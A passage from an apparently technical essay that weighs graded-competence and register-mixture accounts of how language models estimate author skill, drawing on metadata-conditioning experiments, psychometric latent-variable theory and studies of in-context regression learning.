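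Xie and colleagues also proved a result for concepts that vary continuously. A prompt may then be unable to separate the right concept from its close neighbours, but those neighbours make nearly the same predictions, so the remaining error shrinks as the examples get longer. The theory is therefore compatible with both a graded variable and a set of separate registers. No concept in the experiments is better or worse than another, so the experiments show how a prompt could select a register but not that a register has a fixed quality.

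### What each register teaches a model

Myntti and colleagues studied real registers, using English web text that a classifier had labelled. They trained a separate model on each of nine main registers, including how-to instructions, opinion, discussion forums and song lyrics. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They then gave all the models the same nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

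The models trained on lyrics, machine-translated text and advertising were the weakest. On a set of hard science questions they did worse than random guessing. The other registers had more varied profiles:

- How-to instructions produced one of the best models for reasoning about physical objects, but one of the worst for broad academic knowledge.
- Informational text, such as encyclopedia articles, produced the best model for academic and science questions but a middling or poor one on most other tests.
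- Narrative text produced a model that did well on social situations and barely beat guessing on the hard science questions.

These profiles are hard to describe with one number per register. A strict register-mixture account should therefore give each register a separate quality for each kind of task, which adds more numbers but does not change how the account works.

The results are only indirect evidence about competence, because the tests measure what a model can learn from a register, not how often the register's authors are right. An error-free recipe may still teach a model nothing about law. Each of these models also saw mostly one register, so none of them had to recognise a text's register. A model trained on the natural mixture of all registers outperformed them all. It may have selected the right register for each test, or it may have acquired broader knowledge.

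### Training with source labels

If a model has to work out which source it is reading, labeling the source should make training easier. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting the website's address, such as Wikipedia's, before each document. They did not train the model to predict these addresses, and they removed them for the last tenth of training so that the finished model would also work without them.

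A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, against 55.7% for one trained without labels. Without labels, the model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. Models of other sizes gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The team ran each experiment only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training with three different sets of text, the average varied by about 0.1 points. This suggests that the one-point gain is real, although the repeats don't measure variation from the first nine-tenths of training.

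The team then replaced each site's address with a fixed random string, and the average was again 56.7%. A random string contains no information about quality, so it can only show which documents belong together. The model must learn what each group is like from the documents, as the register-mixture account supposes. But Gao and colleagues also considered that labels might help the model organise what it learns without learning which groups are good. The experiment is therefore better evidence for grouping by source than for a fixed quality in each group.

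Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses until the end of training, the average without addresses fell to 50.3%. The model may have relied on the addresses and never properly learned to identify the source from the text, or documents without addresses may have been unfamiliar to it. Experiments with artificial grammars support the first explanation. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with labels were worse than other models at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but about as good when the prompt was long.

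A partial replication shows a similar dependence on prompt length. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They labelled each document with its web address, except for a random tenth. With five worked examples in the prompt, the labels raised the average on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8%. With no examples, the gain was only 0.2 points. When they followed Gao and colleagues' schedule and removed the labels at the end of training, they found no gain, possibly because they used different training text, models and testing software.

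In the same models, style, subject and accuracy can be closely tied together. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi asked a model trained with topic and format labels why Julius Caesar was assassinated, and gave it a label that described only the kind of text, a personal blog about fashion and beauty. When they doubled the label's influence on the model's probabilities, the model answered that it was because "of his taste in makeup".

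### Coarse and fine labels

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no benefit from labels that rated a document's quality on a three-level scale. This seems to be a problem for the graded-competence account, because such a label gives the model the quantity that, on this account, it has to estimate. But the scale may have been too coarse. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same set-up and compared coarse labels with finer ones. Its quality scores came from a program that imitated another language model's ratings of educational value.

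| Label before each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Website address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, about 26 levels | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3% |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

Both accounts can explain why finer quality scores help. The scores might give the model more precise positions on a scale, or sort documents into smaller, more uniform groups. Free descriptions of topic and format also help, even though they do not form a scale, which suggests that small groups are enough. Educational value also differs from correctness, since a page can explain a false theory clearly.

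The meaningless tokens are harder to explain with the register-mixture account. They gave the model no information, yet training with them helped a little. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues examined the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attention to the five tokens differed between documents of low, medium and high quality, but did not differ as clearly between topics or formats. If a model tracked quality only by recognising the kind of text, we would expect topics and formats to separate at least as clearly as quality levels. However, the documents in this comparison were artificial, and the three quality levels may also have differed in style.

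### Invented web addresses

Gao and colleagues also put addresses in front of test questions. If the model relied strictly on a list of stored sources, an invented address should have no effect, because it wasn't in the training data. But the paper's introduction reports that an invented address made of the words "fact", "quiz" and "master" produced a gain of 6 percentage points on questions of common knowledge.

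The detailed results do not support that claim. They show a gain of 6.2 points, from 54.7% to 60.9%, but that was with the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia website. For the invented addresses, the team made up one to suit each test, without trying alternatives, and included five worked examples in the prompt. The average score then rose only from 56.7% to 57.2% in the model trained with address labels, and from 55.7% to 55.8% in the ordinary model. The labelled model gained 0.4 points on the test with the invented "fact quiz master" address and lost 1.5 on an easier science test with its own invented address. With 1,000 questions per test, chance could account for much of a half-point rise in the average.

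If even a small effect is real, it is evidence against the strictest version of the account. An address that never occurred in training matches no stored source, so it should not change the weights. A defender can reply that the new address resembles known ones, because the model may hold one register for quiz pages rather than a separate entry for each quiz website. That register would include typical addresses as well as typical sentences. Suppose that one quiz site in 50 has "quiz" in its address, compared with one in 50,000 other sites. The word alone then multiplies the odds of the quiz register by 1,000, even if the full address is new.

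The reply is plausible, and some evidence fits it. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi put real web addresses in front of their test questions, again with five worked examples, the average score rose from 47.8% to 48.3%. Gao and colleagues got the same half-point gain with invented addresses, so a site's presence in the training data may matter less than the kind of site its address suggests. But the two teams used different models and tests, and both gains are small.

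Training a model with random strings in place of addresses could test the reply more directly. A new random string resembles no known site, so it should have no effect on that model. If it improved the answers anyway, resemblance could not be the reason.

### Variation within a register

The main objection to the register-mixture account is that quality varies widely within any ordinary register. On a mathematics forum, a professor and a confused student may use the same layout, notation and informal tone. Karvonen's chess model distinguished strong players from weak ones with almost no stylistic cues, and Codex wrote worse code after buggy code that looked ordinary. A model that recognised only "forum answer", "chess game" or "Python file" would show none of these effects.

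The natural reply is that registers can be subdivided. "Python file" might cover tidy library code, hurried scripts and student exercises, each with its own rate of bugs. Myntti and colleagues found large differences within broad registers. A model trained only on news, a subdivision of narrative, did much worse than one trained on all narrative. A model trained on descriptions of people and things did better than one trained on the wider informational register.

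Dividing a register into a few quality levels would capture most of the benefit of tracking quality continuously. Suppose that authors in one register have error rates spread evenly between 10% and 60%. A predictor that assumes the average rate of 35% for everyone has an average loss about 0.048 higher than one that uses each author's exact rate. If it splits the register into three equal bands and recognises the right band, the excess falls to about 0.006. Three bands thus achieve about seven-eighths of the possible reduction, and training puts little pressure on the model to make finer distinctions. A short list of fixed levels is therefore a serious alternative to a continuous scale, even where quality itself varies continuously.

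But if the subregisters of Python code share a style and differ only in how often the code is wrong, they already form a coarse scale of competence in Python. With enough of them, no experiment within that subject could distinguish them from a continuous variable. The account also becomes untestable if its defenders can add a subregister whenever a result doesn't fit. To keep it distinct, they must either limit the number of registers in advance or claim that subregisters in different subjects are not linked, so that evidence that an author programs badly need not be evidence that the author is bad at statistics.

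## What each account predicts, and why average quality cannot separate them

Suppose a model has learned just two registers in which people answer exam questions. In the tutor register 90% of answers are right, and in the beginner register 30% are. A prompt that fits both equally well gives each a weight of one half, so the chance that the next answer is right is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

A model that represents competence as one graded variable, set to a middling value, also has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If a researcher asks each model the same question a thousand times, starting from the same prompt each time, each will give about 600 right answers.

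Other averages are just as easy to match. If the tutor register has weight *w*, the chance of a right answer is 30% + *w* × 60%, which takes every value from 30% to 90% as *w* goes from 0 to 1. The weight also changes gradually as the prompt supplies more answers. A tutor is three times as likely as a beginner to get an answer right (90% against 30%), so each right answer triples the odds of the tutor register. A beginner is seven times as likely to get one wrong (70% against 10%), so each wrong answer divides those odds by seven.

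The table below gives the chance that the next answer is right after a prompt that contains only right answers, under the two-register model and two graded models. In the narrow graded model, authors' success rates are spread evenly from 30% to 90%. In the wide one, they run from 0% to 100%, and better authors are more common than worse ones, with the density at a success rate *p* proportional to (1 − *p*)^(−1/3).

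| Right answers in the prompt | Two registers | Graded, narrow | Graded, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 86% |

Average quality rises smoothly in all three models as prompts get better. The rate depends on each model's initial uncertainty, which a researcher usually doesn't know, and the wide graded model stays within about two points of the two-register model. A smooth rise is therefore no evidence for a graded variable. A smooth rise under steering isn't evidence either, since the added vector might only be changing *w*.

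### Spread between documents

The accounts differ once the model writes several answers in one document, because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. In the two-register model, a few early right answers raise the weight of the tutor register, which makes further right answers more likely. Most documents therefore end up firmly in one register or the other, and the number of right answers varies a lot between documents.

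For ten answers by an author who is known to be right 60% of the time, the variance of the number of right answers is

10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4

The mixture's variance has two parts. The variance within each register is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 for beginners and 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 for tutors, which averages 1.5. The difference between the registers adds 3² = 9, because beginners average 3 right answers and tutors 9, each 3 away from the overall average of 6. The total is therefore 10.5.

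It would be convenient if a high variance meant registers and a low one meant a graded variable. But a graded model that has read only a short prompt is also unsure about its author, and this widens the spread. In general, if authors' success rates have mean *μ* and variance *V*, the number of right answers in *n* attempts has variance

*n*μ(1 − μ) + *n*(*n* − 1)*V*

With ten answers and a mean of 60%, this is 2.4 + 90*V*. If competence is spread evenly from 30% to 90%, *V* is 0.03 and the total is 5.1. In the wide graded model *V* is 0.09, the same as for the two registers, so the total is again 10.5.

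| Model | Average right out of 10 | Variance | Documents with 5 to 7 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author at 60% | 6 | 2.4 | 67% |
| Graded, narrow | 6 | 5.1 | 44% |
| Graded, wide | 6 | 10.5 | 25% |
| Two registers | 6 | 10.5 | 11% |

So variance alone cannot identify the mixture, although a variance near 2.4 would be strong evidence against it if the prompt fitted both registers. The shape of the distribution is more useful, because two registers produce one cluster of documents around 3 right answers, another around 9, and few documents in between.

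The test requires all ten answers to be in the same document. If a researcher restarts the model for every question, each answer is a separate draw with a 60% chance of being correct, and the variance is 2.4 on either account. The temperature should be 1, because a lower one changes the probabilities that the test is meant to measure. Imitation is harder to rule out, because a model that tends to copy its own last mistake will also produce runs of wrong answers, and so a wide spread, without estimating anything about an author.

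### A middling author in a long context

A long document by an author who is right 60% of the time is a sharper test. A graded model can represent this author. After 50 answers, 30 of them right, the narrow graded model estimates the author's success rate at about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. The two-register model has no register with a success rate near 60%, so either register describes the author poorly.

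The choice depends on the accumulated evidence, measured here in nats, the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural ones. A wrong answer favours the beginner register by ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 nats, and a right answer favours the tutor register by ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 nats. For an author who is right 60% of the time, the average evidence per answer is

0.4 × 1.95 − 0.6 × 1.10 ≈ 0.12 nats

in favour of the beginner register. After 50 answers this comes to 5.96 nats, and e^5.96 is about 390, so the odds are about 390 to 1 that the author is a beginner. The model now expects only 30% of further answers to be right, although it has just read 50 answers of which 60% were.

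The evidence favours neither register when an author's success rate is ln 7 / (ln 7 + ln 3), or about 64%. The two-register model drifts towards beginners below that rate and towards tutors above it. The switch is abrupt, because replacing one wrong answer out of 50 with a right one changes the odds by a factor of 3 × 7 = 21.

| Right answers out of 50 | Odds, beginner to tutor | Next answer right, two registers | Next answer right, graded (narrow) |
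|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 390 to 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 31 | 18 to 1 | 33% | 62% |
| 32 | about even | 62% | 63% |
| 33 | 1 to 24 | 88% | 65% |
| 35 | 1 to 10,500 | 90% | 69% |

A real 60% author doesn't always get exactly 30 out of 50. About a third of such authors would get 32 or more, and most of those would push the model towards the tutor register. Averaged over many such authors, the two-register account still predicts that about 48% of the next answers will be right, a much less striking result than the 30% it predicts after exactly 30 right answers. Researchers should therefore fix the number of right answers in the prompt, or look at each document separately, and then vary the share of right answers in small steps. The model's output should follow that share if competence is graded, and jump if there are two registers.

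The answers also need to carry as little style as possible, as bare numbers do. If they were written in ordinary prose, thousands of words of stylistic evidence could make the model's inference about the register so firm that 50 answers would hardly change it. The test also assumes that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones as it processes them.

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues had almost this design. Accuracy fell steadily, whereas two registers should have produced a sudden drop. But a larger set of registers could also produce a steady fall, as could simple imitation of earlier errors, so the result is evidence only against accounts with very few registers.

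### The same problem in psychometrics

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they try to determine whether a disorder such as depression is a distinct condition or the far end of a scale that everyone is on, because they have only the answers to questionnaires and tests. A factor model explains the answers by one or more continuous quantities, called factors, while a latent-class model explains them by membership of one of a few groups. Both models assume that the answers are unrelated once a person's factors or group are known, so any correlation between answers must come from differences between people in those factors or groups.

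The two models can imply exactly the same covariances, which measure how far pairs of answers vary together. In the two-register example, the covariance between any two answers in a document is the product of the two weights and the square of the gap between the registers:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09

A single factor that raises the chance of each right answer by 30 percentage points per standard deviation gives any two answers a covariance of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. More classes may need more factors. The average scores of two classes always lie on a line, and those of three classes lie on a plane. In general, *K* classes can differ in at most *K* − 1 independent directions, so *K* − 1 factors can reproduce their covariances.

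Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, credit the statistician David Bartholomew with showing this result for continuous measurements in a 1987 book. They warn that a population of six classes will probably yield a neat five-factor solution, and cite Molenaar and von Eye (1994), *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables*, for an illustration.

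Covariances leave out some of the information in the data. When classes are far apart, the scores are skewed or form separate clusters, and a model that assumes normally distributed factors fits them badly. Lubke and Neale simulated data to find out when this is enough to identify the right model. They generated 100 data sets of each kind, with ten scores per person and about 200 people per class. They compared class models, factor models and combinations of the two on several measures of fit, including the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

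When the data came from two classes 3 standard deviations apart, this criterion selected the correct model in 97% of data sets. When the classes were 1.5 standard deviations apart, it never did, and on average it favored a single continuous factor. The supposed factor explained very little of the variation in the scores, which could still have made a careful analyst suspicious. When the data came from one factor, the criterion was right 93% of the time.

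But it was right only because the correct model was among the candidates. When Lubke and Neale considered class models alone, the same simulated one-factor data appeared to contain three classes, and large samples made this mistake worse. A researcher who looks only for registers in a language model can likewise expect to find some. The covariances can reveal the mistake, though. Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model*, found that a two-class model fitted to data from one normally distributed factor reproduces the variances but underestimates the covariances.

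Answers marked only right or wrong contain less information than scores do. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) shows that if each author gives *m* answers, the data determine only the first *m* moments of the distribution of success rates, which are the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ᵐ, where *p* is an author's success rate. Two distributions that share these moments cannot be told apart from the data, however many authors there are. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows that two answers per author are too few to recover even a two-group mixture, because there are three unknowns (the two success rates and the size of one group) and only two independent equations.

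Three answers per document are still too few to tell a scale from a pair of registers. Suppose competence is spread evenly from 30% to 90%. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 right answers are then 10%, 27%, 36% and 27%. Two equally common registers with success rates of 42.7% and 77.3% give the same four numbers. With four answers, two registers can no longer match the scale, but three can, and six are enough for ten answers. Levine (1989), in *Ability Distributions, Pattern Probabilities, and Quasidensities*, proved that for any test of fixed length that measures one smoothly distributed ability, some finite set of ability levels gives every pattern of answers the same probability as the smooth distribution does.

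More answers narrow the possibilities but still leave some open. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes that the known moments still bound the distribution. People soon tire of answering questions, but a language model can produce hundreds of answers in one document, and researchers can read its probabilities directly.

Researchers can also vary the text they give a model. In *Kinds versus continua*, Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) review the statistical methods for distinguishing groups from scales and recommend adding experiments and repeated measurements of the same individual. The long-context test does both by controlling the evidence and tracking one model's predictions as the evidence accumulates.

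### Accounts between the two

Borsboom and colleagues also conclude that groups and scales can coexist, and that other structures are possible. The same is true of competence in a language model, where at least three intermediate accounts are plausible.

**Several skill variables.** The model might hold a separate graded estimate for each subject, with correlations between them. Suppose that skill in programming and skill in statistics are both normally distributed, that an author of average skill gets half of the tasks right, and that the prompt shows that its author is one standard deviation below average in programming. If the two skills are identical, the expected success rate in statistics falls from 50% to 16%. If their correlation is 0.5, it falls to 35%, and if they are unrelated, it stays at 50%. This account predicts partial transfer between subjects, and stronger transfer between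 related ones. Fuentes and Mueller found higher scores when a user's occupation matched the question, which would fit this account well.

**One variable within each register.** The model might first identify the register and then estimate the author's skill within it. Chess transcripts would have one scale of skill, and forum posts about mathematics would have another. Like a graded model, such a model could represent an author with a 60% success rate after a long prompt, but evidence of skill in one register would have little effect on its estimate in another. Each scale might also have its own limits. If the homework scale runs from 20% to 70%, no homework prompt could raise the success rate to 90%.

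Statisticians already fit models of this type, called factor mixture models, with a continuous factor inside each class. Masyn, Henderson and Greenbaum (2010), writing about child development, judged that such hybrid models had essentially removed the boundary between categorical and continuous latent variables.

The model might have many registers ordered by quality, at 30%, 40% and so on up to 90%. A 60% author matches one of these exactly, and a 63% author is close enough to it that the mismatch hardly matters. Each answer from the 63% author favours the 60% register over the 70% register by only about 0.009 nats on average. The odds between these two registers would take about 500 answers to reach 100 to 1, and even then the model's prediction would be only three points too low.

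### When the dispute becomes verbal

The disagreement cannot be about the number of levels. Levine's theorem implies that a long enough list of registers can match a scale on any given test. Computers also store activations with limited precision, so even a "continuous" variable inside a network has only finitely many values.

*A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) offers a better criterion. Groups are like positions on a scale if their members vary and the groups differ only in amount, and like true categories if their members are alike and the groups differ in kind. The framework treats difference in kind as a matter of degree. Registers that differ only in how often their authors are right would be positions on a scale. How-to instructions and encyclopedia articles differ in kind, since the models that Myntti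 and colleagues trained on each were good at different things.

A set of registers does everything a graded variable does if the registers are closely spaced in quality, neighbouring ones share a style, and the levels are linked across subjects, so that evidence of poor programming also shifts the weights for statistics. In that case the dispute is only about wording. If any of these features is missing, the two accounts predict different results in some experiment.

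### Style, subjects and the inside of the model

One such experiment compares spelling with correctness. Suppose that tutors misspell a word in 5% of their sentences and beginners in 50%. In the two-register model, the weight *w* determines both spelling and correctness. If 60% of answers are right, *w* is one half, and 27.5% of sentences must contain a misspelling. Lowering the quality of the answers should also make the spelling worse. On the graded-competence account, competence can fall while the spelling stays at the tutors' level. The test needs prompts in which spelling and correctness vary independently, such as correctly spelled wrong answers and misspelled right answers. The test could not rule out a model with a register for every combination of style and quality, but those registers would give the model a separate scale for competence.

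Transfer between subjects is a useful test when the subjects rarely occur in the same kind of document. If buggy code makes later proofs worse, the cause could be a shared variable or a register of student homework that covers both programming and mathematics. Chess commentary and tax advice rarely appear together, so they make a better test. If the model uses a shared variable, evidence of competence in one should still affect its writing on the other. Separate registers would give little reason to expect this effect.

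A graded reading from a linear probe cannot separate the two accounts either, because the two-register model also has to track a continuous quantity, the log odds of the tutor register, which rises by 1.10 with each right answer and falls by 1.95 with each wrong one. A probe could read these log odds off the activations, and they would look like a scale of competence. After long prompts by authors whose skill levels are known and varied, a graded model's readings should spread out in order of skill, while a two-register model's readings should mostly cluster at the two ends, because an intermediate reading would mean only that the prompt had not yet provided enough evidence. Chess models such as Maia-2 suit this comparison because the players' ratings are known.

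In principle, the accounts differ most clearly in what they predict beyond the training range. A graded model might exceed 90%, which the two-register model cannot do. But an ideal predictor whose training data contained only authors between 30% and 90% would assign no probability to an author at 95%. To exceed 90%, the network must have learned a smooth rule connecting competence to answers, the rule must still hold outside the range of the data, and the model must have the knowledge to answer better. Exceeding 90% would therefore count against a fixed list of registers if the researcher could rule out other explanations, but failing to do so would be only weak evidence against a graded variable.

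| Test | Graded-competence account | Register-mixture account | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across samples: ten answers per document, many documents | One broad cluster, narrower as the prompt gets longer | Separate clusters, such as 3 and 9 right out of 10 | A wide graded distribution has the same variance; copied mistakes also widen the spread |
| Middling authors: a long prompt with 60% of answers right | Output settles near 60% | Output drifts to the nearest register, 30% in the example | A register near 60% stops the drift; strong style cues can fix the register |
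| Transfer between subjects | Errors in one subject lower quality in all others | Errors matter only where subjects share a register | Homework and similar registers cover many subjects; several correlated skills give partial transfer |
| Separation from style | Correctness can change while style stays fixed | Correctness and style change together | Extra registers for each combination of style and quality |
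| Internal structure: probe readings after long prompts | Readings spread out in order of skill | Readings collect at a few positions | Log odds between registers look like a scale after short prompts |
| Beyond the training range | Higher competence may be reachable | Quality stops at that of the best register | The model may lack the knowledge; a low temperature can remove scattered errors without changing the estimate of the author |

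## Whether training yields a continuous variable or a stored list

These tests are hard to run on natural text, because nobody knows how skill varies among its authors. Researchers who generate the training data themselves know what a model could have learned from it. In several such experiments, a network could either store every rule behind its training data or learn to estimate a rule from a continuous range. None of the experiments involves authors or competence, but they show when training produces each solution.

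### Regression tasks with a known answer

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained Transformers on linear regression. Each task is a set of eight hidden numbers, called weights. Each example has eight inputs and one output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task, and the network predicts each output from the examples before it.

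Before training, the team drew *M* tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and every training prompt used one of them. The team then tested the network on fresh examples of those tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

There are two ideal solutions to compare the network with. The first is a stored list, which estimates the weights as an average of the *M* training tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

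Here wᵢ is the *i*-th stored task, xⱼ and yⱼ are the inputs and output of the *j*-th example, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored task gets more weight the better it fits the examples. This solution has the same form as the register-mixture account, with tasks in place of registers. No other solution does better on the training tasks.

The second is ridge regression, which is ideal when the weights can take any value in the bell-shaped distribution. With a single input, the formula is

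ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

This is the ordinary best-fitting slope, except that σ² in the denominator pulls the estimate towards zero, the slope of the average task, when there are few examples.

Suppose there is one input variable, the noise variance is 0.25 (the value Raventós and colleagues used), and the training data contained only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and 3. The prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 1.8, and each example in it happens to have an input of 1 and an output of exactly 1.8.

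| Examples in the prompt | Slope estimated by the stored list | Slope estimated by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

As evidence increases, an estimator limited to the stored list converges on a wrong answer, while ridge regression approaches the right one. Similarly, a long prompt by a middling author leads the two-register model to a wrong estimate of the author's competence.

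With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the network closely matched the stored list. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and with enough it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

The team also varied the amount of training and found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or about 16,000 to 33,000. More training on the same tasks moved the network towards the stored list below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though the stored list would have predicted the training data better. At 2¹⁵ tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times in the standard training run, so lack of exposure does not explain the result. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training that network four times as long did not move it.

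The team also tested the network on new tasks that lay between pairs of training tasks, which resembles the case of an author whose skill lies between two familiar levels. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network did no better than the stored list at the midpoint. With 2¹⁰ it did better than the list but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

A network might get such results by storing a blurred list, in which each task covers a small region around itself. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored task with a small bell-shaped distribution and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this blurred list, which suggests that it had learned a general rule.

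### How the threshold depends on the tasks

The threshold rises with the number of weights in a task. Raventós and colleagues found it at roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per weight. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the whole range of possibilities, which increases exponentially with the number of weights.

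Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar proportional rule mathematically. They studied a simplified network with a single attention step and none of a Transformer's nonlinear parts, and calculated the gap between its errors on new tasks and on training tasks. With long prompts and plenty of training data, the gap shrinks steadily as the number of tasks grows, and reaches zero when there are as many tasks as weights. A stored list would need exponentially many tasks to close the gap. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the formulas, and experiments with full Transformers showed the same scaling.

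For eight weights, this theory puts the transition at about eight tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of more than 16,000. The two numbers probably measure different things. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, point out that the simplified network cannot represent the stored list exactly. Its transition therefore shows how many tasks are enough to learn a general rule when the list is not a strong alternative. A full Transformer can represent both solutions, so training also has to favor the general rule over the list.

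In these experiments, tasks vary equally in every direction, but authors probably do not. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to structured tasks, whose weights vary more in some directions than in others. The simplified network handles new tasks best when they vary in the same directions as the training tasks did. When the new tasks are badly matched to the training tasks, adding more training tasks can increase the error. The paper's measure of this mismatch also predicted the errors of a two-layer Transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

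If the same holds for authors, a model should be best at estimating the qualities in which authors differ most. Suppose authors differ greatly in general carefulness but only slightly in their knowledge of commas. A model would then learn to estimate carefulness well, even for an author unlike any in its training data, but would estimate knowledge of commas poorly.

### Whether the continuous solution lasts

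Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the claim that, with enough tasks, more training moves a network away from the stored list. They trained Transformers on regression, classification, and predicting draws from urns of several types of ball. In each setting, the networks behaved like a stored list, a continuous solution, or a mixture of the two.

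They explain the balance between the two solutions as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The stored list fits the training data better, but it has to contain every task, so it is more complex. The continuous solution is a short rule whose length does not depend on the number of tasks. In their model, the log odds of the stored list are

γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K₁^β − K₂^β)

*N* is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the list predicts the training data on average. K₁ and K₂ are the complexities of the list and the continuous solution, which the team estimated as the compressed size of the program and data each solution needs. The constants α, β and γ depend on the setting and have to be fitted to the network's behaviour. The log odds determine how much weight each solution gets in the network's predictions.

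Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network uses the continuous solution. As training continues, the list's better fit counts for more and eventually outweighs its complexity, and the network switches to the list. Adding tasks delays the switch because a longer list is more complex and has a smaller advantage in fit, since a list of many tasks scattered over a range gives almost the same predictions as the range itself. The time to the switch therefore grows faster than the number of tasks, and it can approach infinity if the advantage in fit becomes small enough.

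The formula matched the networks closely, explaining an average of 97% of the variation in their predictions in the regression experiments. But the team fitted the constants to some of the same networks' predictions, and the measure of complexity is crude. In 3 of the 72 sets of conditions tested, it failed badly enough that the team multiplied one of the compressed sizes by five to correct it.

The dispute with Raventós and colleagues is partly about measurement. They measured how far a network's predictions were from those of ridge regression, and found that this distance kept shrinking above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compared the network's distances to ridge regression and to the stored list. Suppose these two solutions are 10 units apart, and a network is 3 units from ridge regression and 9 from the list. After more training, the distances are 2.5 and 8. The network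 has moved closer to ridge regression, but its distance to the list has fallen by twice as much.

Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks, where the networks moved towards the list but still generalised well after 100,000 training steps and had not completed the switch. They expect such networks to switch eventually, though perhaps only after very long training. Other networks, trained at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment), levelled off before they reached the list. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some of them closer to it, but the effect was sensitive to small changes in the training procedure.

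Later work suggests that the outcome depends on the network's capacity. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. These chains are like the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues, but with visible states. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks stored them. With more, they first learned a general rule and later switched to storing the chains. The switch took longer as the number of chains grew, and from this trend Gibson and colleagues estimate that the delay becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. They suggest that a network of this size cannot reliably store and retrieve so many.

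Chance also matters near the lower threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting values. Some learned the general rule quickly, while others never learned it in the time available. The two solutions develop in different parts of the network, and the one that predicts better early on receives more of the later training, so a small early lead can decide the outcome.

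Cagnetta and Christensen give a theory of how much data the switch takes. In their artificial language, a topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the words in the vocabulary, and each document draws all its words from one topic. The continuous solution counts how often each word has appeared in the document so far, adds one to each count, and converts the results to proportions. It works equally well for topics that never appeared in training. The stored-list solution identifies the topic, then uses that topic's stored probabilities.

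If there are *D* topics and *K* words in the vocabulary, the list contains about *D* × *K* values. An ideal learner that has read *N* documents of *T* words each has an average excess loss, compared with one that knows every topic exactly, of approximately

D(K − 1) / 2NT

The list therefore becomes useful once the training data contains more words than the list has values. The amount of data needed for the continuous solution does not depend on the number of topics, so this solution appears first when there are many topics. One-layer Transformers closely followed both predictions, with no constants fitted to their behaviour. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the network will inevitably switch to the list as the training data grows, unless a limit on its size or training prevents it.

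These results are compatible. When there are many tasks, a network learns the continuous solution first, then switches to the stored list if it has enough capacity, data and training time. Raventós and colleagues may have seen no switch above their threshold because it would have taken much longer than they trained, or because their network was too small to store so many tasks. The evidence for the second explanation is mixed. Giving their smaller network more capacity raised its threshold, but widening the larger network's layers did not.

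### From tasks to authors

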